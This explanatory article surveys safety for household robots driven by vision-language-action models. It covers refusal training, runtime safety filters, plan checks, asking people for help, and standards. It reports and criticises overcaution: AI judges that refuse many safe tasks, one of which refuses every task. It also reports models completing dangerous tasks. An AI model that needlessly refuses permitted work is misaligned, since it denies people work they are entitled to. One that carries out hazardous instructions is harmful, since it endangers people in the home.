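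Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained only on harmless demonstrations got better at dangerous tasks as they got better at harmless ones. By the end of training, π0, the older model from Physical Intelligence, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones in simulation.

Counting only completed tasks understates the danger, because a robot may come close to causing harm and fail only because it drops the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached the point just before the harm would become irreversible, such as holding a fork at the opening of a socket. In the dangerous tasks, π0 reached that point in 61% of runs, almost twice as often as it completed the task.

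### Training a robot to refuse

A model that learns by copying demonstrations can't learn to refuse unless some of the demonstrations show a refusal. Chen and colleagues generated such demonstrations automatically. In each one, the robot arm begins a dangerous task, approaches the object or target, and returns to its starting position before the critical point. The team trained π0 and another model, VLA-Adapter, on equal numbers of refusals and normal demonstrations.

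In simulation, π0's rate of dangerous completions fell from 33% to 4%, and the share of dangerous runs that reached the critical point fell from 61% to 6%. Its success rate on harmless tasks stayed at 36%.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with π0 on a real Franka arm. They tested five kinds of task, each with two harmless instructions and one dangerous one, and ran each instruction 100 times. A soft dummy stood in for the baby, and the power strip had no mains power. Without refusal training, the arm completed 39.6% of the dangerous tasks and 46.0% of the harmless ones. With refusal training, it completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks (two of 500 trials) and 47.4% of the harmless ones.

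Before the training, the robot gave the dummy the dangerous object in 82 of 100 trials, and afterwards in none. It still completed 83% of the harmless handovers, down from 89%, so it wasn't refusing everything. In the tests where the dangerous task was throwing away valuables, its success at throwing away harmless objects fell from 42% to 35%, but a difference of that size could be chance.

It is less clear whether the robot learned to recognise danger or only to retreat when given certain instructions. The twins differ in their instructions as well as their objects, so a robot could pass by linking particular words with the movement back to the starting position, while largely ignoring the scene. The refusals it learned from also seem to cover the same tasks as the tests. If so, the 0.4% shows that refusal training works for hazards the maker has thought of, but not that a robot trained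 not to put a fork in a socket would also refuse to drape a wet cloth over it.

The errors in simulation seem to come from learned associations. After refusal training, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of tasks that looked and sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Putting metal in an outlet or a phone on a hob was much easier to suppress. The real arm did not have this problem with the baby task, but there was only one dangerous instruction per kind of task, so there were few opportunities for confusion.

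A better test of understanding would keep the instruction the same and change only the scene, so that "turn on the burner" is safe in one run and dangerous in the next. It would also include kinds of hazard not seen in training. A robot that had only learned to refuse certain phrases would do no better than chance on the first part and would probably fail the second.

Training a robot to retreat from dangerous instructions may be good enough in a factory, where the list of tasks is fixed and engineers can add a refusal for each known danger. A household robot needs refusals that carry over to unlisted cases. It should also explain them, because if its arm simply returns to its starting position, the owner can't tell whether the robot has refused the task, failed to find the object or broken down, and may well repeat the instruction until the robot carries it out.

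### Refusing too much

Refusing harmless tasks, known as over-refusal, can itself cause harm, for instance if a care robot won't bring a patient the right medicine. It can also make justified refusals less effective, because people who have heard many needless warnings tend to ignore the next one.

Any test of refusal therefore has to measure both how often the robot accepts a dangerous task and how often it refuses a safe one. Chen and colleagues report both rates for VLMs that judged the twin tasks separately from the model moving the arm. For fire hazards, Qwen3-VL-32B flagged every dangerous task but also a third of the safe ones. For damage to property, it flagged none of the tasks, safe or dangerous, and rated the risk of throwing away somebody's valuables at 0.1 out of 1.

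Suppose a household gives its robot 10,000 instructions a year, about 27 a day, and 100 of them are dangerous. The table applies the overall error rates of three judges to these instructions and adds a robot that refuses nothing.

| Judge | Dangerous tasks accepted | Safe tasks refused | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, using image and words | 17 of 100 | 1,366 of 9,900 | 5.7% |
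| Qwen3-VL-32B, using words only | 8 of 100 | 2,475 of 9,900 | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the image only | 0 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 1.0% |
| None (refuses nothing) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | – |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuses every task, so it would rank first on a test that counted only the dangerous ones. When Qwen3-VL-32B receives the image as well as the text, its needless refusals fall by nearly half, but it accepts about nine more dangerous tasks. A robot running it would still refuse almost four harmless requests a day.

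Most refusals are needless because dangerous instructions are rare. If a share *p* of instructions is dangerous, and the robot refuses a share *r* of the dangerous ones and a share *f* of the safe ones, then the share of its refusals that are justified is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.83, at least half of the refusals are justified only if *f* is below about 0.8%. The measured rate for Qwen3-VL-32B is 13.8%. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the safe tasks in HazardArena are designed to resemble dangerous ones, and most chores, such as folding socks, don't. The rate of needless refusals in a home would probably be lower than the rate in the table, but nobody can calculate it from these tests.

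LBJ-Bench doesn't provide the number either. It shows how often each model completed the safe tasks, but not how many of the failures were refusals. Fable 5.2 completed 75% of them, and it could have failed the rest through excessive caution or a poor grip. The benchmark also has too few safe runs. Each model did 12 safe scenes three times. By the rule of three, 36 runs without a refusal would show only that the rate of needless refusals is below about 8%. Showing that it is below 0.8% would take roughly 375 safe tasks without a refusal.

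The right balance between the two errors depends on what is at stake. Let *q* be the robot's estimate of the chance that a task is dangerous, *h* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of a needless refusal. Refusing is better than obeying when

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*c*, which means *q* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If a kitchen fire is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the robot should refuse whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 0.01%. If the worst outcome is a stained tablecloth, perhaps 10 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold rises to about 9%. A robot with one fixed threshold would either accept too much risk of fire or refuse too many low-stakes tasks. The robot also needs to estimate very small probabilities accurately, and none of these benchmarks tests whether models can do this.

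A robot can avoid much of this trade-off by asking a question, but only if it has noticed the hazard. Asking "There's a cloth on the burner. Shall I move it first?" delays the owner by a few seconds, which is much less harmful than a fire and less annoying than an uncooked dinner.

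## Safeguards while the robot is running

A robot's questions to its owner come from the same model that may have missed the cloth on the burner. Robots therefore also need safeguards that limit or check the model's output while the robot is working. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando suggests treating a VLA's output as a proposal instead of a command, and letting controllers inside the robot make the final decision to stop. The table lists the main layers of safeguards, from the motors up to the plan.

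| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Pace | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-rated functions | Joint angles, motor currents, stop buttons, presence scanners | A speed or force limit, or a stop | About every millisecond | Body safety |
| Safety filter | The proposed motion and the positions of nearby things | The closest permitted motion | Tens of times a second or more | Body and environmental safety |
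| Filter based on meaning or prediction | Camera images and object names | The same, with limits that depend on the object | 15 to 45 times a second | Environmental and semantic safety |
| Plan check | The next step, a description of the scene, written rules | Approval, a change or a rejection | Once per step | Semantic and environmental safety |
| Asking a person | Possible next steps and their probabilities | An action or a question | Seconds to minutes | Semantic safety |

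### Limits that the model can't change

Safety-rated functions run separately from the learned model, so a bad output from the model can't switch them off. They also have to run much faster than the model. In one set of experiments on a real arm, described below, a VLA produced commands 15 times a second, while the low-level controller ran 1,000 times a second. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 6.7 cm between VLA commands, but 1 mm between controller cycles.

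These functions mainly protect people from the robot's own motion. The existing force limit of 140 N for a person's chest would still let a robot crush a plastic cup that buckles at 12 N, and a cloth placed gently on a flame still burns. Stopping can also be the wrong response, for instance when a robot is mid-step or carrying hot oil.

Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) also criticizes independent stops because they halt the whole robot and give engineers little insight into what the model did wrong. Its author, Andrew Singletary, runs 3Laws, a company that sells a filter that corrects the robot's motion instead of stopping it. His example is a 2024 test in which the filter kept a US Air Force research aircraft within set limits on altitude and acceleration. An aircraft can measure both directly, but a kitchen robot has to work out from camera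 images where a glass is. That is much harder to certify, so a filter of this kind can't replace a safety-rated stop.

### A gripper approaching a glass

A common type of safety filter uses a control barrier function, which is a number *h*(*x*) that measures how much safety margin the robot has in state *x*. (Earlier sections used *h* for a height and for the cost of harm.) The state is safe while *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. In its simplest form, the filter allows a motion only if

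d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. If it shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it follows *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero.

Suppose the gripper is approaching a glass that it must not touch. Let *h* be the distance to the glass minus the clearance the robot has to keep. Moving towards the glass at speed *v* reduces *h* at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes

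*v* ≤ *αh*.

With *α* = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 20 cm/s when it has 10 cm of spare distance, 10 cm/s when it has 5 cm, and 2 cm/s when it has 1 cm.

The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the model outputs velocity *u*₀, the filter picks the permitted velocity *u* for which |*u* − *u*₀|² is smallest. For example, if the model outputs 0.3 m/s towards the glass and 0.4 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the first to 0.2 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. It doesn't change motion away from the glass.

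A larger *α* makes the robot brake later and harder. While the gripper is moving at its speed cap, it decelerates at *αv*, which is 0.4 m/s² in the example. With *α* = 10, it could be moving at 1 m/s at the same distance, but it would then have to brake at 10 m/s², slightly more than gravitational acceleration. The full glass of water described earlier tolerates about 0.6 m/s², so a robot carrying it at 0.5 m/s needs an *α* of 1.2 or less.

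How often the filter must update depends mostly on what else is moving. If the glass doesn't move and *α* is 2, even two updates a second would in theory keep the gripper out of the forbidden zone. But a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 10 cm in about 60 ms, so near people the filter has to update many times more often.

If the robot has to pick up the glass, the designer replaces this distance limit with a force limit, but only between the glass and the fingers that grip it.

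### Wrong positions and conflicting limits

The proof that *h* stays positive assumes the robot has the true value of *h*. If the camera places the glass 3 cm too far away, the filter still lets the gripper approach at 0.06 m/s when the true margin is zero, and the gripper can end up 3 cm inside the clearance. Adding 3 cm to the clearance solves this on an open table, but in a crowded cupboard it may leave the gripper no path. If the camera misses a glass altogether, the filter has no *h* for it and cannot protect it.

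Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors can push a machine out of its safe set. The same condition then brings it back. At *h* = −0.02 m, the gripper has to retreat at at least 0.04 m/s. This restores the lost clearance but doesn't help if the glass is already broken.

Two limits can also contradict each other. Suppose the glass is 0.1 m in front of the gripper, a hand is 0.1 m behind it, both measured as spare distance, and the hand is approaching at speed *w*. To protect the glass, the gripper must move forward at no more than *αh*₁. To protect the hand, it must move forward at no less than *w* − *αh*₂. Both are possible only if

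*w* ≤ *α*(*h*₁ + *h*₂),

which is 0.4 m/s here. If the hand comes at 0.5 m/s and the gripper can't move up or sideways, no permitted motion exists, and the software needs a rule for which limit to break. Protecting the hand should obviously come first, but somebody has to program that priority in advance.

Motor limits cause the same problem, since a robot may be unable to brake as hard as its filter requires. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where a solution exists. The tests cover only machines with linear equations of motion, so they don't apply to an arm with seven joints.

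### Safe but stuck

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a real Franka arm controlled by one of two VLAs, π0.5 or GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The table shows how often the arm finished the task without a collision, with 20 runs per entry.

| | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
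|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter, after training on varied paths | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Filter, after training on ways around obstacles | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none of the 240 runs with it. By the rule of three, the collision rate with the filter is below about 1.3% under these conditions. But the filter pushed the arm into positions that the training demonstrations didn't include, and from there the models often failed to finish. Huang and colleagues largely fixed this by using more varied demonstrations, while keeping the total number the same.

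The better-trained models still needed the filter. Without it, the two retrained versions of π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% and 65% of runs in the sponge task, and in only 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

The filter also covered only the robot's hand, which it represented as an ellipsoid and kept away from the obstacle. It wouldn't have stopped the elbow from hitting somebody. A household robot would need a separate *h* for each part of its body and everything it carries.

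### Limits that depend on the object

A filter that uses only the shapes of objects would let a robot carry a cup of water over a laptop as long as nothing touched. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, added a language model that turns object names into limits on the robot's motion. Their robot first builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images. For each object in the scene, GPT-4o takes its name and the name of the object in the gripper. It outputs whether the held object may pass above, under or around the other object, whether the robot should be especially careful near it, and whether the gripper may tilt.

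Each answer from the language model changes the filter. When the robot is carrying water near a laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and keeps the gripper out of that space. The robot may still carry a dry sponge over the laptop. An answer of "caution" makes the margin shrink more slowly, as a smaller *α* would. The language model answers before the motion starts, so the filter can run 45 times a second.

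GPT-4o found 99% of the more than 50 limits that people had listed, but 40% of the limits it proposed were not on the list and would restrict the robot needlessly. Brunke and colleagues also adjusted their prompt until it did well enough on validation data, so results in a new kitchen may be worse.

People then steered the arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. When the arm carried water near a laptop and books, it violated some limit 59% of the time without a filter, 42% with a filter that knew only shapes, and never with the full filter. These figures include only violations of the limits GPT-4o had generated, so a danger that GPT-4o overlooked wouldn't have been included. The full filter also doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright, because it treats the limit on tilting as a penalty rather than a strict constraint, to reduce the risk of finding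 no solution.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter that takes limits stated in words, such as "avoid the milk box". In simulation, a robot moving a block to a target always succeeded without the filter but hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs. With the filter, it hit one in 46% and succeeded in 40%. Giving the filter exact positions instead of camera images raised success to 60% but left collisions at 46%, so poor perception doesn't explain the remaining collisions. The filter responded partly to the words. In scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, the robot touched the permitted one in 74% of attempts and the forbidden one in 26%.

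Training such a filter requires a way to label failures, and a VLM would be convenient for this. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 VLMs on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the violations. Google DeepMind has since released a successor, which may do better.

### Predicting a spill

An *h* for spilling sweets from an open bag is hard to write because it would have to describe how the bag folds and how the sweets slide. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead trained a filter to predict the spill.

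Their method uses a function *ℓ*(*s*) that is negative once a failure has happened. A second function, *V*(*s*), is negative as soon as the failure has become unavoidable:

*V*(*s*) = min{*ℓ*(*s*), max *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))},

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*, and the maximum is over all available actions. A state is therefore safe only if nothing has spilled yet and at least one action leads to another safe state. In a simulated test with blocks, the filter recognised at step 14 that two blocks were going to fall. They had fallen over completely by step 28.

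For the sweets, a neural network learned *f* from 1,300 recordings of a Franka arm handling a bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling any sweets in 150, and spilled some in the other 150. People labelled the images that showed spilled sweets. While the robot works, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action 15 times a second and takes over if *V* falls too low.

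The researchers tested the filter on a model that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were a single sweet. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A second model, which already lifted the bag properly, did equally well with and without the filter, so the filter wasn't blocking everything.

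The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues say it has no formal assurance, since the predictions, the failure labels and *V* can all be wrong. Training also requires examples of the failure. These are easy to collect for spilled sweets, but collecting 150 recordings of kitchen fires would be dangerous.

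### Why nobody can write *h* for the blanket

A robot shouldn't leave a blanket on a heater. For a particular blanket and heater, an engineer could define *h* as the distance between them minus one metre. This would work, but only because someone had already identified the danger.

To write the rule in advance, the engineer would have to cover everything that burns, including towels, newspapers and dressing gowns, and everything that gets hot, including toasters, lamps and stoves. The rule would also have to account for whether the heater is on or is set to switch on tonight.

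The word "leave" creates a second difficulty. Holding a blanket over a heater for a second does no harm, but leaving it there and walking away can. An *h* based on the distance between blanket and heater stays constant as the robot walks away. An *h* based on the blanket's temperature would fall as the blanket heats up, but the robot can't affect it from the next room. No motion would then satisfy the filter, because a barrier function works only if the robot's commands can change *h* in time.

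Software like that of Brunke and colleagues can avoid the first difficulty by creating the limit after it has detected the blanket and the heater. Its reliability then depends on the language model's judgement, which no proof about *h* covers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a robot with general abilities may need guardrails that draw on equally broad knowledge of danger.

### Checking the plan before it runs

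The danger from the blanket is easier to catch in the plan, before the robot picks anything up. A plan check compares each proposed step with written rules and approves, changes or rejects it. For example, a rule could forbid putting anything flammable within a metre of a heater unless the heater is unplugged.

Ordinary software can apply such a rule only if the plan comes in a fixed format. Ando suggests a form with ten fields, including the goal, the skill the robot will use, the conditions that must hold first, speed and force limits, and what to do if the check fails. Each plan also expires, for example after 500 ms, so that the robot doesn't act on an old view of the room. A person walking briskly covers 0.8 m in that time. Ando reports no tests of the design, so it isn't known how many dangerous plans it would catch or how many harmless ones it would reject.

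Since the check runs once per step, it can take a second or so without slowing most chores much. It fails if nobody has written the relevant rule, or if the description of the scene is wrong. It also can't detect dangers that aren't described in the plan, such as the path of the robot's elbow. Feng and colleagues warn that a fault in perception can lead to an unsafe action that no high-level check detects. For example, if the rule says "unless it is unplugged" and the robot wrongly classifies the heater as unplugged, the check will approve the step involving the blanket.

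### When the robot should ask

A robot that is unsure can ask a person, but it needs a threshold for how unsure it must be before asking. Language models' own confidence isn't reliable for setting that threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets it from examples with known answers.

Suppose someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" when there are a plastic and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model lists possible next steps and gives each a probability. To set the threshold, the maker first tries the model on nine similar situations and notes the probability that it gave to the right answer:

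0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10.

The maker wants the right answer to be among the options the robot keeps at least 80% of the time. The method uses the eighth value, 0.30, as the threshold, and the robot keeps every option with at least that probability. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

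This works because a tenth situation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so in eight cases out of ten its right answer will have a probability of at least 0.30. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, but if they are poor, the threshold falls and the robot asks more often.

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, their mobile robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of the trials. Without help, it chose correctly 62% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous, so a robot in a home would probably ask less often. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movements that follow, and the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is correct and that the person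 answers correctly.

A bigger weakness for safety is that the guarantee is only an average across all instructions. If 100 of a household's 10,000 instructions are dangerous, a robot that is right 85% of the time could get all 100 wrong. The maker could set a separate threshold using only dangerous examples, but for a target error rate *ε*, the method needs at least 1/*ε* − 1 of them, or else the robot has to keep every option and always ask. An error rate of 0.1% would require at least 999 dangerous situations with known answers.

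An instruction can also be dangerous without being ambiguous. "Lay the cloth on the burner" has one obvious meaning, so the model may give that action a probability of 0.98, and the robot may go ahead without asking for clarification. Conformal prediction would help only if refusing were one of the options and the model gave it a realistic probability.

Newer methods are meant to reduce needless questions and to cover more than the choice of plan. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) corrects a VLM's overconfidence before setting the threshold, so the robot keeps fewer options and asks less often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of a task to set the threshold for asking an expert, which accounts for small early errors that cause a failure later.

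Asking too often can also reduce safety. Sinha and colleagues warn that it can overwhelm the people who have to answer. The robot also needs a safe way to wait for the reply, which may take minutes if the owner is in the shower. Waiting is easier before the robot picks up a pan of hot oil than while it is holding one.

### When every layer misses the same danger

Google DeepMind compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, a comparison that works only if the layers fail in different situations. Suppose three layers each miss a certain danger 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if they use the same camera and glare blinds it in 2% of cases, all three miss the danger at least 20 times in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

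Current safeguards share a lot with the systems they check. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the VLA and the filter used the same cameras, so neither could detect an obstacle that the cameras missed. The filter of Tabbara and colleagues processes images with the vision-language part of π0.5. If it were used on a robot controlled by π0.5, the filter and the controller might misread the same scene. A second VLM that checks the first one's plan is also less independent than it seems if the two were trained on similar data.

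One perception error can get past several safeguards, as when a VLM takes a lit burner to be off in strong sunlight and somebody asks the robot to put a cloth on the stove. The plan check approves, because its rule applies only to burners that are on. The semantic filter sets no limit, because it has received the same wrong description. The instruction is clear, so the robot doesn't ask for clarification. The cloth catches fire even though the arm moves slowly and gently, well within its safety-rated limits.

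Checking the same camera image again would probably repeat the mistake. A gas valve that reported its position to the robot would avoid this mistake, because its signal doesn't depend on the camera or the VLM. The plan check could then reject the cloth under its existing rule.

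## Showing that a robot is safe enough

A gas valve that reports its position closes one gap in what the robot knows about the kitchen. The robot's maker still has to convince somebody else, such as a regulator or an insurer, that the gaps nobody has found yet are rare enough. No single test can show this for a robot that takes open-ended instructions, so the maker has to combine many kinds of evidence into one argument, usually a safety case.

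### From intended use to monitoring

Showing that a robot is safe enough takes six steps. The first four follow the risk assessment that manufacturers must carry out under the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

1. State what the robot is for, where its limits are and how people are likely to misuse it.
2. Find the hazards within those limits.
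3. Set a requirement for each hazard, based on how severe and how likely the harm is.
4. Assign safeguards. The maker has to remove a hazard if possible, then guard against whatever remains, and only then warn the user.
5. Gather evidence that the safeguards meet the requirements.
6. Monitor the robot after release and correct the argument where it proves wrong.

Open-ended instructions make the first step harder. A circular saw has one intended use, but the owner of a household robot can give it a new one with each instruction. It is therefore more practical to limit the objects the robot may handle and the places it may go than to list its tasks. The Regulation also covers misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", which probably includes telling a robot to put a cloth on the hob.

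For the fifth step, *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that makers use layered evidence, combining scenario tests, simulation, operating data, backup systems and monitoring. The paper summarises a panel of car and robot engineers, who thought this was needed because nobody could list every scenario in advance. Older methods such as hazard analysis remain useful, but engineers have to extend them to cover training data and performance that drifts over time.

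### What UL 4600 requires

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It covers machines that operate without human supervision, mainly self-driving cars. The maker supports each safety claim with an argument and evidence, works through long lists of topics that engineers tend to overlook, and gives a reason for leaving any out. Somebody independent of the design team then assesses the result. The standard has no pass mark and prescribes no particular sensor or test.

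UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds after release. If the maker claims in its safety case that a car detects pedestrians at 50 m, it has to track how often the car first detects one closer than that, even when nobody gets hurt.

Most of this method works for robots because it doesn't depend on roads. The lists of topics need more changes, since many of the topics concern traffic and a household robot needs others, such as raw food, toddlers and medicines. The indicators may be the hardest part to transfer. A car's sensors register a crash, and its recordings can show that it detected something late, but a robot that has left medicine beside a baby may record only a completed task. To count such events, the maker needs a way to recognise the danger the robot missed.

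### A robot that fetches and carries

For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might fetch and carry things around a flat. Its maker limits it to loads of 2 kg and a top speed of 0.25 m/s, and excludes knives, hot objects and lifting people. Because it has wheels, it doesn't collapse when its power fails, as a humanoid can. It puts things down on a table instead of handing them over, which removes the most frequent reason for contact with people. The owner can still ask it to move any object these limits allow to any place in the flat.

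Some of the hazards found in the search have little to do with motion. Someone could trip over a robot that has stood in a dark corridor for an hour. The robot could leave a cardboard box on a cold hob that someone later turns on. A full safety case would need a claim for each hazard, but the table shows only one claim for each kind of safety.

| | Body safety | Environmental safety | Semantic safety |
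|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The robot is at rest before anyone approaching at up to 3 m/s reaches it | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 carries of liquid wets something it could ruin | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks leaves an object where it could seriously injure someone or start a fire |
| Safeguards | A safety-rated scanner that stops the robot when anyone comes within 1 m | Limits on tilt and acceleration; 40 cm of clearance from electronics | The model's refusals, a plan check with written rules, and questions to the owner |
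| Evidence | Analysis of hardware faults; measured stopping times | 3,000 clean carries past a dummy laptop | Tests with staged hazards; monitoring after release |
| Main doubt | People the scanner can't see, such as a child behind a sofa | Spills too small for anyone to notice | Hazards that nobody thought of |

The 1 m comes from the formula for protective distance. If the system takes 0.1 s to react and the robot takes another 0.15 s to stop, a child running at 3 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time. The robot's own movement adds 0.04 m, and the allowances for reach and measurement error add 0.2 m. A cooking robot with this rule would stand idle much of the time, but a robot that fetches things can usually wait.

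The first two claims conflict. Stopping from 0.25 m/s in 0.15 s means decelerating at 1.7 m/s², which is just enough to spill the full glass from the earlier example. Braking at the gentler 0.6 m/s² takes 0.42 s and raises the protective distance to about 1.8 m. A cup with a lid would be simpler and fits the rule of removing a hazard before guarding against it. If a conflict remains, the safety case has to state which claim takes priority. Li and colleagues describe planners for self-driving cars that rank their rules this way, with the safety-critical ones highest.

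Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar range of safeguards: semantic reasoning before the robot acts, low-level systems such as collision avoidance, and operating practices based on existing industrial standards.

The semantic claim is by far the weakest. At two minutes per task, a robot that does 10,000 tasks a year moves for about 330 hours. A scanner with less than one dangerous hardware failure in a million hours would therefore fail in a given household less than once in about 3,000 years, though this doesn't count people it fails to detect while working properly. Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 tasks are dangerous. In LBJ-Bench, the test of models controlling a simulated arm, the lowest harm rate among the capable models was 24%. The semantic claim allows one dangerous situation a year, but at that rate the robot would create 24.

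A plan check that caught nine out of ten of those would leave 2.4 a year, which is still too many, and it would reach that rate only if it didn't miss the same hazards as the model. Fetching and carrying also involves the hazard that the models handled worst, medicine beside a baby or food. The maker could add medicines to the excluded objects, which would remove much of the risk but also one of the main reasons an older person might want such a robot.

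### Borrowing from the car industry

Robot makers might be able to use the car industry's other standards as well as its safety-case method. Shaoshan Liu, a computer engineer, proposed this in *Establishing Standards for Embodied AI*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2024. Liu counts more than 50 standards for intelligent electric vehicles, some for parts and others for complete vehicles. Robots use many of the same sensors, motors and batteries and also work close to people, so Liu would adopt the battery standards almost unchanged and write robot versions of the car standards for functional safety and cybersecurity.

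Robots would get two further levels. One covers usage scenarios, because the same humanoid may work in a factory or a home, and the other covers groups of robots that work together. Liu also proposes a single score that combines a robot's safety, reliability, performance and usability, so that buyers can compare products.

Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They reviewed policy in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom and call industrial-robot standards and self-driving-car laws "insufficient". They argue that existing robot rules don't suit machines that are highly autonomous or keep learning, and that both traits undermine the usual methods of testing. They want mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable.

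The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Perlo and colleagues include surveillance, job losses and discrimination among the risks, and battery and braking standards were never meant to cover these. They also support industry-led standards while legislation catches up, and say policymakers should build on existing frameworks. Liu says standards for usability and for groups of robots are underdeveloped or missing.

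The main difficulty is with Liu's third level, where Liu suggests measuring a robot by its task completion rate. As the simulations with NVIDIA's GR00T showed, a completion rate can leave out nearly all the damage a robot does. A single overall score has a similar weakness, because an excellent battery could offset poor judgement about medicines. Perlo and colleagues mention a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, a mistake that none of the car standards Liu lists would catch. The car standards for parts should transfer well, but robots also need new standards for how they use those parts.

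### Rules for homes and workplaces

The rules that apply depend first on where the robot works. ISO 10218 applies in factories, and the unfinished ISO 25785-1 is meant for balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. The table lists the other main rules.

| Rule | Where it applies | Status | Body | Environmental | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; the revision covers service robots at home and in business | 2014 edition in use; revision in final approval in June 2026 | Yes | Partly | Only in general terms |
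| ISO 25874 | Robots that neither ISO 13482 nor ISO 10218 covers | Working draft in June 2026 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, except some household appliances | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes | "Where appropriate" | Indirectly, through foreseeable misuse |
| China's plan for humanoid standards | Humanoids in general | Draft; comments closed in September 2026 | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |

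The robot that fetches and carries fits ISO 13482 best. The 2014 edition deals mainly with injury to people, though it includes pets and property where appropriate. It requires that a robot's wrong decisions not create an unacceptable risk, but has no test for whether a model can spot a dangerous instruction. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, sets requirements for physical contact with people and adds material on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval almost a year later. An earlier version of the revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for carrying people or taking part in road traffic.

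ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at a much earlier stage. It is meant to contain requirements that industrial and service robots share, but it excludes robots covered by either of the two main standards, so it will mostly apply to robots that fall outside both. It also excludes robots with special hygiene requirements, which may matter for a robot that handles raw chicken. According to ISO's schedule, the comment period for the second working draft began in April 2026.

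China's draft plan for at least 100 key standards is broader and less definite. The plan, from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, includes requirements for ethics and social impact and ways to grade what humanoids can do. Xinhua reports that more than 100 humanoid standards are already in development or early study in China and elsewhere. The plan has a heading called "safety governance", but this doesn't show whether a robot will have to recognise a lit burner. China also wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, so many robots may start work before most of these standards exist.

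### The EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU rules have the most legal force of the four, but they may not apply to the robot in the example. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives. A home robot with Wi-Fi could well count as such an appliance, and other product-safety law would then apply.

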